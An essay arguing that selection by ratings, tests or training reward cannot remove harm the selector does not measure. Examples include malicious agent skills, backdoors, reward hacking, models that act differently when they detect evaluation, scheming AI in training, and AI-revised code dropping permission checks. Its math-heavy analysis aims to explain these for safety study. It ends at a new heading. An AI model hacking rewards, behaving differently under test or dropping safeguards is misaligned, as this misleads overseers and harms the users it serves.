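# Why selection for usefulness cannot filter out covert harmful behavior

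## What does a selection process see, and what is covert harm?

A selection process is any procedure that keeps, copies or strengthens some candidates and drops others. Software users run one when they install certain programs and ignore the rest. A company runs one when it trains an AI model by strengthening whatever behavior scored well. Such processes are good at producing things that work, but it is less clear whether they weed out things that do harm, because something that works well can also do harm.

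Suppose a free program converts documents from one format to another perfectly, with every table and footnote intact. While it runs, it also copies the user's passwords and sends them to a stranger. Its users compare it with a few rivals, find that it makes the fewest mistakes, give it five stars and recommend it to colleagues. They judged it only on its conversions, which are the best available.

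This invented case closely resembles a real one. Crouse (2025) reported in *FBI 'Increasingly Seeing' Malware Distributed In Document Converters* that the FBI's Denver office warned on March 7, 2025 that criminals were spreading malware through working document converters. The converters "will do the task advertised", according to NDTV's *FBI warns of malware risks in free online file converters*, but the file they return can give criminals access to the victim's computer. The tools can also search the submitted documents for social security numbers, banking information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

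A selection process's criterion is the signal it acts on, such as downloads, ratings, test results or a reward. Utility is how well a candidate does the job that its user or trainer measures. For the invented converter, the criterion is the star rating, the utility is accurate conversion, and the two agree. Covert harm is harm that leaves measured utility intact and that the selector does not notice when selecting. A converter that steals passwords does not meet this definition if it also garbles tables, because it will lose its users over the tables even if they don't know about the theft. Nor does one that announces the theft on its start page, because users will leave when they learn of it.

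A harm can be covert without anyone intending to hide it, and it is covert only to a particular selector at a particular time. A user who looks only at the converted file sees no sign of the theft, while an engineer who watches the program's network traffic might spot it in minutes. Once a newspaper reports the theft, its readers know about it too.

This problem differs slightly from the one described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) apply that law to AI in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They describe benchmark scores and training rewards as stand-ins for something else, and say that selecting on them can expose the mismatch. The converter has no mismatch of that kind, because its users wanted good conversion, rated conversion and got it. The harm was in something else the converter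 did, which nobody was measuring.

A harm can go unrecorded because it falls on someone other than the person choosing. A developer who installs a login library learns quickly whether logins work, but a flaw that exposes passwords hurts the site's visitors, who had no say in the choice. Harm can also come too late to be recorded. A thief may wait months to use passwords stolen by a file converter, and by then users have already rated the converter and have no reason to connect it with an emptied bank account. Other harms occur only under rare conditions. If the converter copied passwords only from computers belonging to banks, even a careful trial on any other machine would find nothing wrong. Waiting longer before judging a tool exposes delayed harm but does little about harm to strangers, and harm under rare conditions may stay hidden until someone looks for the condition.

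### Choosing software and training models

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so adding one package can bring in code from many strangers. Programmers download packages from public databases called package registries. The npm registry, which serves the programming language JavaScript, held over a million packages by January 2022.

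Nobody reads the code of a million packages, so developers choose by other signs. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab, 2022) asked 118 JavaScript developers to rate seventeen factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation had the highest mean rating (4.64), followed by downloads (4.30), stars, which are a mark of approval on the code-hosting site GitHub (3.97), and vulnerabilities (3.70). The paper also compared 2,527 packages, some with many other packages depending on them and some with few, and found that the heavily used ones stood out by their downloads, their stars and the length of their introductory file. Only about 13 percent of the developers who received the survey answered it, but interviews with 25 practitioners, reviewed in *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023), gave similar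 results. Those developers relied on popularity, frequency of changes and number of contributors.

So developers do care about security, but the survey's security item concerned vulnerable dependencies. In practice, that means flaws that someone has already found and listed, which excludes a theft that nobody has discovered.

A similar market has grown up around AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. An agent skill is a saved set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. The standard, published on the Agent Skills website, requires only a folder containing one text file with a name, a description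 and instructions.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites crawls in which one skill marketplace grew from 15,082 listings in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. The paper examines 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, one of which displays stars and the other downloads. Neither number has much to do with what a skill can access. Once installed, it can access whatever the agent can, including files, the network and stored credentials. Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run commands on the computer, and 13 percent showed evidence that they could access credentials. Developers can list the tools that a skill has advance approval to use, but only 770 of 6,061 readable listings declared any, and 59 percent of those understated what the skill could do. None of this makes a skill malicious, as the paper notes, but a user who picks by stars learns almost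 nothing about what the skill could do to them.

Reinforcement learning selects among ways of behaving rather than among products. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a common version in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The model receives a question $Q$ and produces several attempts, $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. The checker $V$ gives each attempt a score, $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely and attempts like those that scored 0 less likely. The cycle then repeats with another question.

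Reinforcement learning scores a model's answer, but the resulting update affects everything the model did in that attempt. If a successful attempt also deleted a log file, that round of training makes the deletion slightly more likely too. Over many rounds, a habit that doesn't affect the score should become less likely about as often as it becomes more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training does to a model's goals, describes reinforcement learning as a process that selects patterns inside a model by the behavior they visibly cause. Its example is a coding agent that earns reward for each test passed, plus a score from a second model that grades answers (a reward model). Anything that changes neither the test reward nor the reward model's score is outside the selection criterion.

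A steadily rising score doesn't necessarily show that a model is getting better at the intended task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against a formal specification of what they should do. Over a run of roughly 200,000 verifier calls, average reward on problems kept out of training started at 0.022 and rose quickly. But a program can pass the verifier by meeting a weak specification, and the paper warns that the curve measures success with the verifier, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks."

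### Planted, learned and neglected harm

Planted harm comes from an attacker. A malicious package usually does its damage when someone installs or loads it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent works on the user's task. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that this helps the attacker because reading credentials looks like setting up a login, and collecting files looks like gathering context. Of the 703 malicious skills it sorted by method of delivery, 607 offered a harmless-looking task that first required installing a fake dependency. After one use of another malicious skill, project-init, every new session of the agent fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

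Confirmed malicious skills are a small share of what the marketplaces offer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 in a snapshot of 98,380 skills, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 among 134,934 that wrapped an attack in legitimate-looking functions. Both counts are lower bounds because they include only what detectors caught. Many of the other skills flagged in the larger scan were harmful but hardly covert, since they openly used words like "stealer".

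Planted harm in an AI model is often a backdoor, which is behavior added to a model or program that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In an early example from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category the researchers had chosen. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), contrasts backdoors with attacks that damage a whole model. Damage to a whole model shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, while a backdoor affects only a small set of inputs.

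A model can learn harmful behavior without an attacker if a shortcut earns it more reward. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites models trained on human approval that became more persuasive, which led human graders to accept wrong answers more often. ImpossibleBench, described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), is a more direct test. It gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. Reward hacking is covert when the person or program doing the selecting doesn't detect the shortcut, so it isn't covert if a trainer reads the code and rejects it.

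The remaining kind is neglected harm, where nobody attacked and no shortcut was needed, but the care that would have prevented the damage earned no credit. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), for example, the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble data that arrives over a network in fragments. All three passed every public test. Yet of the attacks that gave a conclusive result, 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 succeeded against the respective programs. The programs put the fragments in order and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the instructions included a rule about overlaps. The same model was capable of writing the safer program, because in another condition of the experiment it did include the check, and attacks succeeded 0, 2 and 0 times out of 9. The public tests gave credit for correct reassembly but none for refusing bad data.

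Other work on AI-written code has found the same gap. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 security failures, 52 of which arose because the agent's repair introduced a new vulnerability. In ten of these, the agent had written a password or signing key into the code, often within otherwise correct login logic. For each publicly catalogued vulnerability, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) required the flawed program to pass the functional tests and fail a security test, and the repaired program to pass both. Of 226 vulnerabilities, 215 met this requirement. Because the tests were designed to produce this result, the figure doesn't estimate how common such flaws are. But a selector using only those functional tests would have no basis for preferring the repaired program in any of the 215 cases.

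### Blind, breeding or cleansing

People disagree about what selection does to covert harm, and the survival ratio makes their disagreement easier to state. This ratio is the chance that a harmful candidate survives one round of selection, divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Each round multiplies the odds of harmful to harmless candidates by the ratio. If the ratio is one, harmful candidates keep their share of the population, and any other value compounds from round to round.

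On one view, selection is blind to covert harm, so the ratio is one. Users who rate conversions will promote the thieving converter and an equally good honest one at the same rate. Similarly, good scores in training don't show what produced them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on AI motivations, makes a strong version of this claim, that nearly identical behavior in training can be followed by radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motives behind it. The blind view predicts that a long record of usefulness is little evidence about whether harm is present, but it doesn't predict that harm will spread.

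On a more pessimistic view, selection increases covert harm, because care takes effort and shortcuts are rewarded. The ratio is then above one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a coding agent that wants only to pass the correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests and scores well with the reward model. When the reward is flawed, training therefore favors some other motives more than the ones the developer intended. Ajeya Cotra had made a related point in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, where she wrote that security holes in the system that generates the reward may select against straightforward honesty. *When Talk Isn't Code* reports a hint of the effect. Attacks on the web-protocol programs of the model MiniMax-2.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time when the model had no tests to work with,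 and 42 percent in a condition where its programs passed all the functional tests. But the rate was 25 percent again in a further condition, and the result covers only one model and one protocol, so it does not establish a general rule.

The hopeful view is that selection mostly removes such harm, because harm is a disadvantage and gets found out, so the ratio is below one, at least over time. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that market competition has pushed AI companies toward models that behave better. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a similar claim about training, which *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes in order to dispute it. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) would make the plan less likely, since the circuitry it needs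 could serve the task instead.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. If a harm has no effect on anything the selector measures, then almost by definition selection cannot filter it out. People on both sides can accept this. Those with the hopeful view can still doubt that many harms stay hidden for long, and those with the darker view can doubt that many harms have no effect on what is measured, since skipping a safety check saves work.

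Each view could be right in some settings. Security firms and reporters watch a public registry, whereas in a training run a program may score every attempt without anyone reading more than a handful. Evidence from one may not apply to the other. For each experiment or incident, we should ask whether the share of harmful candidates rose, fell or stayed the same in that setting.

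## What happens to a trait that the criterion does not measure?

### The odds of harm after many rounds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how the survival ratio acts on a population. The evidence here is that a candidate survived a round of selection. Let $H$ stand for a harmful candidate, $C$ for a clean one and $S$ for surviving the round. Written in odds, Bayes' rule is

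$$\frac{P(H\mid S)}{P(C\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S\mid C)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(C)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the survival ratio, $r$. The second is the odds of harm before the round. If $r$ stays the same, every further round multiplies the odds by $r$ again, so

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times r^n.$$

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 packages, of which 20 are harmful. The starting odds that a package is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Users then select packages over five rounds. Half of the remaining clean packages drop out of use in each round, leaving about 31 after the fifth. The number of harmful packages left depends on $r$.

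| Survival ratio | Chance that a harmful package survives one round | Harmful packages left after five rounds, on average | Harmful share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.02 | about 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 4.7 | about 13% |

When $r$ is one, selection removes harmful and clean packages at the same rate. It removes nearly all the harmful ones, but someone who picks a survivor at random still runs the same 2 percent risk as at the start. That 2 percent is an average over outcomes that vary by chance because the numbers are so small. There is a 53 percent chance that no harmful package lasts all five rounds, and when one does, harmful packages usually make up more than 2 percent of the survivors.

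Suppose a package's survival depends only on its rating, and harmful packages have the same distribution of ratings as clean ones. Then any cutoff lets through the same fraction of both groups, so the ratio of their survival rates is exactly one. Users who keep only the top 1 percent instead of the top half will get better packages, but the same share of them will be harmful.

If harm lowers the rating even slightly, selection eventually removes it, but this may take many rounds. If each round multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to cut them tenfold, and if it multiplies them by 0.99, it takes about 229.

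The odds formula assumes that packages stay as they are. A more general result, the Price equation, drops that assumption. George Price, who had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before turning to evolution, derived it to describe how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

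Here $z$ is the value of the trait in one candidate and $\bar z$ is its average over all candidates. The candidate's fitness, $w$, is how much it contributes to the next round relative to the average candidate. The first term is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait do better than average. The second term accounts for changes in the candidates themselves.

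To apply this to the registry, let $z$ be 1 for a harmful package and 0 for a clean one, so that the average of $z$ is the harmful share, $p$. If no package changes, the second term is zero and only the covariance remains, a special case that *The Price Equation Program* also sets out. With two kinds of package, the covariance comes to

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(r-1)}{1-p+pr}.$$

The harmful share stays the same when $r$ is one, rises when $r$ is larger and falls when it is smaller. When $r$ is 1.5, the first round raises the share from 2 percent to 2.97 percent, and the odds formula gives the same figure.

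The second term covers packages that turn harmful after people have adopted them, for instance because someone stole the author's account. If one clean package in a thousand turned harmful in each round and $r$ were one, the harmful share would rise from 2 to about 2.5 percent over five rounds, with no contribution from selection.

Some critics regard the Price equation as empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer joking that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the equation is useful as a definition of selection rather than as a prediction. The odds formula calls for the same caution, because it shows what would follow from a given ratio but not what that ratio is for real packages or models.

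### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A positive covariance between harm and survival doesn't show that harm helps a candidate survive. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in 1984, and restated the distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

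Sober used a child's toy as an illustration. *From Toys to Games* describes it as holding balls of several sizes and colors above a series of platforms, each with narrower holes than the one above. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If these all happen to be green, shaking the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Sober's slogan, which the blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes from his 1984 book, is that "selection of" does not imply "selection for".

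Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that evolution could support the distinction. They argued that if two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one was selected for, because natural selection has no mind with which to prefer either. Hearts, for example, both pump blood and make a thumping noise. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober answers that the fact is causal and that experiments can uncover it. One could muffle a heart while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while keeping the noise, and see which animals do worse. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together.

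The same experiment works on the document converter that steals passwords: we can remove the theft, change nothing else, and see whether the ratings change. If they don't, users never selected for theft, even if half the market now runs the version that steals. An equally good copy without the theft would then compete equally well. If theft gave the converter an advantage, the copy without it would lose, and offering users more such copies would do little good.

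Harm can therefore spread without being an advantage. Biologists call the genetic version hitchhiking. As Sober explains, selection for one gene can make a neighboring gene more common, even a harmful one, because organisms tend to inherit the two together. An attacker who wants many victims has a reason to build a good converter. If attackers work harder at quality than the average honest author, the survival ratio will be above one, and theft will spread by hitchhiking on accurate conversion.

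Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, connects this to machine learning. Starting from the Price equation, the paper derives a general form for one step of change,

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The parameters $\theta$ can be the traits of a population or the numbers inside a model. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is how steeply performance rises with each parameter. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the movement, $\mathbf{b}$ covers effects such as momentum, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. Natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way of training neural networks) are special cases.

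In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ is the table of how the traits vary together. For two traits, harm and usefulness, the part of the change in average harm that comes from $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{harm})\, f_{\text{harm}} + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{harm}, \text{usefulness})\, f_{\text{usefulness}}.$$

If the criterion ignores harm, $f_{\text{harm}}$ is zero and the first part disappears. Selection can still change an unmeasured trait through the second part, which depends on how the trait is connected to usefulness. Harm increases when harmful candidates tend to be more useful, decreases when they tend to be less useful, and stays the same when there is no connection. Frank states that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it gives no reason to expect any particular connection between harm and usefulness in a trained model.

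### Eight attempts at one task

A small reinforcement learning example shows how the covariance arises in training. A model attempts the same task eight times. Four attempts succeed without leaking private data, two succeed but leak it, and two fail without leaking it. The checker tests only for success, so all six successful attempts score 1, including the two that leak data, and the two failures score 0.

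A common training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives the formula. An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is now the reward of attempt $i$ rather than a survival ratio, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The mean here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every success therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58 and every failure about −1.73. The clean successes and the leaking successes get exactly the same number.

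In the notation of *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the method gives this advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The tokens that copy the private data and the tokens that solve the task both get +0.58.

Training on this group alone would make leaking more common. Both leaking attempts succeeded, but only four of the six others did, so the survival ratio is 1.5. The average advantage is +0.58 for the leaking attempts and −0.19 for the others. If one of the two failed attempts had also leaked, the ratio would have been about 0.83, the leaking attempts' average advantage would have been −0.19, and training would have made leaking less common. Over thousands of groups, such chance differences average out, leaving any lasting tendency for leaks to occur with success or with failure.

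*Gradient Coupling* (2025), which studies flawed actions by AI agents, makes a similar point. It proves that GRPO should on average discourage an action that risks failure if the action is equally common in successful and failed attempts. It adds that if the action is more common in successes, its expected advantage can be positive and training may keep reinforcing it. Training may also fail to remove an action that is more common in failures. Agents repeated themselves more often in failed attempts, so training should have suppressed this habit, but it did not suppress it effectively.

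When leaking spreads by accompanying success, the share of successes that leak should stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the best solution to GRPO's objective when rewards are pass or fail and there is a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The solution depends only on an answer's reward, the reference model, and statistics of the model from the previous round, so two answers with the same reward gain or lose probability by the same factor. If a third of the reference model's successes leak, as in the example, a third of the trained model's successes will leak too.

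So if training brought the model to success on every attempt, leaking would rise from 25 to 33 percent of attempts and stop there. The ratio of 1.5 doesn't keep compounding because it came from the clean failures, which are now gone. At that point every reward in a group equals the mean, so the task no longer pushes the model toward or away from leaking. Real training is messier than this idealized solution, but the example shows why a hitchhiking harm can level off while a harm that is itself an advantage keeps spreading.

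All this concerns leaks that occur during training. If the model would leak only for a certain customer, and that customer's name never comes up in training, then no attempt contains a leak and no advantage can update the behavior directly. The behavior can still change, because the model shares parameters across situations, so an update that improves its coding may also strengthen or weaken its tendency to leak. The mathematics does not determine, in general, which will happen.

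### Models that behave alike when tested

The strongest version of the blind view concerns candidates whose behavior is identical wherever the selector looks. In February 2026, Igor Santos-Grueiro stated it as a theorem about testing AI models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
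2. The models under consideration include some whose behavior can depend on signs that an evaluation is taking place.
3. At least two of these models behave identically in all the interactions that the evaluator observes, and differently in some others.

No test based on those interactions can distinguish the two models. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's answers. Both models give each answer with the same probability, so every transcript, and therefore every set of test results, has the same probability for both models. Any rule that accepts or rejects models based on those results will accept both equally often, so their survival ratio is exactly one, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

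Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an imaginary agent crossing a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts it meets afterwards do. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another follows the safe path where guardrails are dense and takes a risky shortcut where they are sparse. A third does not seek shortcuts but navigates by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. The tests cannot distinguish the agent that takes shortcuts from the one that gets lost, though a developer would want to treat them differently.

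The proof rests almost entirely on its third assumption, that two models behave identically in every case the test covers. It follows almost immediately that the test can't separate them. The important question is whether real models come in such pairs. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limitation rather than a universal impossibility, and offers one constructed example, a small language model (Llama-3.2-3B) fine-tuned so that it complied perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of an evaluation and diverged when the same purpose was only implicit.

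A further result limits how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and use. If the model's input carries $I$ nats of information (units based on natural logarithms) about whether it is being tested, the probability of any set of actions can differ between the two settings by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. The difference must be zero if the input carries no such information, but the bound allows up to 20 percentage points with only 0.02 nats. The bound applies to behavior averaged over many inputs, so it does not rule out severe harm on a very rare one.

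The theorem does not establish how likely a model that passes is to be the bad member of such a pair. The December 2025 essay on AI motivations introduced the behavioral selection model, which comes closer to addressing that question. The patterns that training selects inside a model include motivations, each of which favors actions that seem likely to bring about a certain result.

The essay compares motivations using a diagram of causes. In the coding example, the agent's actions affect the tests passed and the reward model's score, which together make up the reward. Reward determines which patterns still have influence once the company releases the model, and that influence has consequences in the world. An AI could aim at a result at almost any point along this chain and still behave as training favors.

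Suppose one AI wants reward and passes the tests because passing them earns reward. A second wants something that will happen years later, such as the production of as many paperclips as possible. It also passes the tests, because it has to get through training to influence anything later. The essay calls such an AI a schemer. A third has no overall aim but has several narrower drives, perhaps one for making tests pass and another for pleasing graders, which together produce the best-scoring behavior. If all three perform perfectly, they all earn the maximum reward. The survival ratio between any two of them is then one, so training does not change their relative odds.

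In that case the outcome depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, a loose term for anything other than selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers. But an AI that wants reward can skip the reasoning from a distant goal to the task at hand, and training may favor the faster route. A model also begins with habits learned from human writing, and its developers may have made their intentions so prominent that following them is the easiest thing for it to learn.

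The essay gives no estimate of how these balance out, and it describes its comparison with Bayes' rule as rough, since long training can wear away some of the initial tendencies. It also argues that training probably won't reach the maximum. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never happened to try them. A motivation can therefore survive without being the fittest, and the argument doesn't establish that a schemer is the likely result.

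### When skipping care pays

In the cases so far, harmful behavior gave no advantage of its own and could at best spread alongside a trait that did. It becomes an advantage when avoiding it takes effort that would otherwise go into something the criterion rewards. The survival ratio can then stay above one as long as there is still effort to shift from avoiding harm to what the criterion rewards.

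In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker shifts effort to them from the others. A school that pays teachers by exam results may get better results but less teaching of whatever the exams leave out. The model can explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even though they have good measures of output and their workers would respond strongly to bonuses, since bonuses would draw effort away from the work that isn't measured.

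Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a medical agent that may ask for information before it recommends an action. One version of its reward is

$$R = U - c\,n,$$

where $U$ is the clinical value of the final action, $n$ is the number of questions asked and $c$ is the cost of each. An extra question is worth asking only if it raises the expected value of the action by more than $c$. For common illnesses it often won't, and the paper notes that such a reward can favor an agent that commits itself after one question, or that keeps choosing an action that does reasonably well on common cases. Average reward goes up while the intended procedure, to gather findings and then decide, gets weaker.

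*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and wants more of each, but gives an AI an objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one feature means reducing another. The paper's first theorem is that if the AI's optimization converges, it converges to a state where every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted feature a little and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

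Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no amount can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes them, the total first rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who checked the total halfway would have concluded that the objective was working well.

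A second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually does this sort of damage. Roughly, it must be impossible to make up for a feature that keeps getting worse by increasing the others, and the features left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters because ignoring a feature does little harm if it can't get much worse than it is.

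Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the economists' model to AI training with five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions ($K$) than there are ($N$).
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are limited to a fixed budget.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

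Their Proposition 1 needs only the first four and the assumption that the agent behaves as if maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Developers give dimension $i$ a true weight $w_i$. The agent gives a measured dimension the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, where $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and gives an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than what the developers actually want, drives the agent's behavior. More effort always improves quality, but with diminishing returns.

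Under these conditions, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the developers would choose, and it puts in less whenever both would put in some. The result is worse by the developers' own standard. The agent gives an unmeasured dimension less weight, relative to its true weight, than it gives any measured one. Because its total effort is fixed, it shifts effort away from the unmeasured dimension.

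Suppose a coding agent has 10 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the reward measures, and checking its inputs for attacks, which the reward doesn't measure. Both tasks matter equally, with all weights set to 1, and quality on each is the square root of effort. The developers would want 5 units on each. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the agent puts 8 units into the tests and 2 into the checks. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it puts only about 0.1 into the checks. An agent that put 5 units into the checks would be safer, but it would score lower on the tests, so selection by test score would eliminate it.

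The fifth axiom supports the prediction that evaluation will cover a smaller share of quality as agents gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality, and developers can run only five checks per tool, their coverage falls from about 90 percent to about 10 percent. Wang and Huang prove that coverage goes to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, so the percentages mean less than they seem to.

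They also note that effort spent on a measured quality may improve an unmeasured one. For example, careful reasoning about a program can make it both more likely to pass its tests and harder to attack. This overlap weakens the effect, but in Wang and Huang's account some distortion remains unless the overlap is perfect. The size of that distortion has to be measured, because it does not follow from the proof.

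All these results are about effort diverted from one good thing to another, so they fit harm from neglect well but planted theft much less well. Kimi-2.6's programs that joined fragments of data without checking for overlaps are a plausible case of neglect, since the public tests would have given no credit for the check. A few lines that copy passwords save the converter no effort, and if anything they take a little. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an unmentioned feature falls because lowering it frees resources for something else. If stealing passwords frees nothing that improves conversion, the theorem gives no reason to expect theft.

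Theft might also gain an advantage if the thief used the proceeds to keep the converter free or to pay for better programming. An honest rival without that income would have trouble competing, so the survival ratio would be above one because the theft funds the converter's usefulness. But this is a claim about a particular market, and it needs evidence from that market because it doesn't follow from a theorem about limited effort.

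In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues also apply the argument from effort to AI agents that improve themselves by writing, testing and keeping their own tools. They argue that selection will strip such an agent's library of its safety checks. A tool that validates input or verifies permissions takes time and sometimes blocks a task. Unless the criterion gives credit for safety, they argue, a faster tool without the check will win, and over many generations the checks will disappear without any attack. The paper's experiments tested whether planted attacks persisted in two agent frameworks, not whether selection removes safety checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It says that unsafe updates can be retained when selection omits a constraint, and that usefulness and safety are not necessarily opposed.

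*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled experiment that comes closer to testing the idea. It started with correct programs that decided whether to carry out requests, and language models repeatedly revised them. Some models were told to make the programs more efficient, and others to make them clearer. The original program checked permission before every protected action. One more efficient version stored the answer and checked again only when a version number changed. It passed every test in the initial suite.

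After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw a permission without changing the version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had revised, 22 now took actions without authorization. The original programs, kept unchanged for comparison, all still worked correctly. The effect depended heavily on which model did the editing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse work that they should have done, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The shortcut had done no damage under the old rules, so the safeguard looked redundant until the rules changed, and only some models had removed it.

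Zhang and colleagues then ran a related experiment with 48 revision histories, varying only the scores the system used to choose a program from its archive. With scores from the old tests, the system kept choosing the same 22 unsafe programs through the hundredth revision, although every affected archive contained a correct one. When the scores came from tests that covered the new rules, it chose a program that passed every test in all 48 histories. Six of those 48 programs still took unauthorized actions when the researchers tried combinations of events that the updated tests had left out.

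## Why do people keep installing popular software that harms them?

### Qualities that use does not reveal

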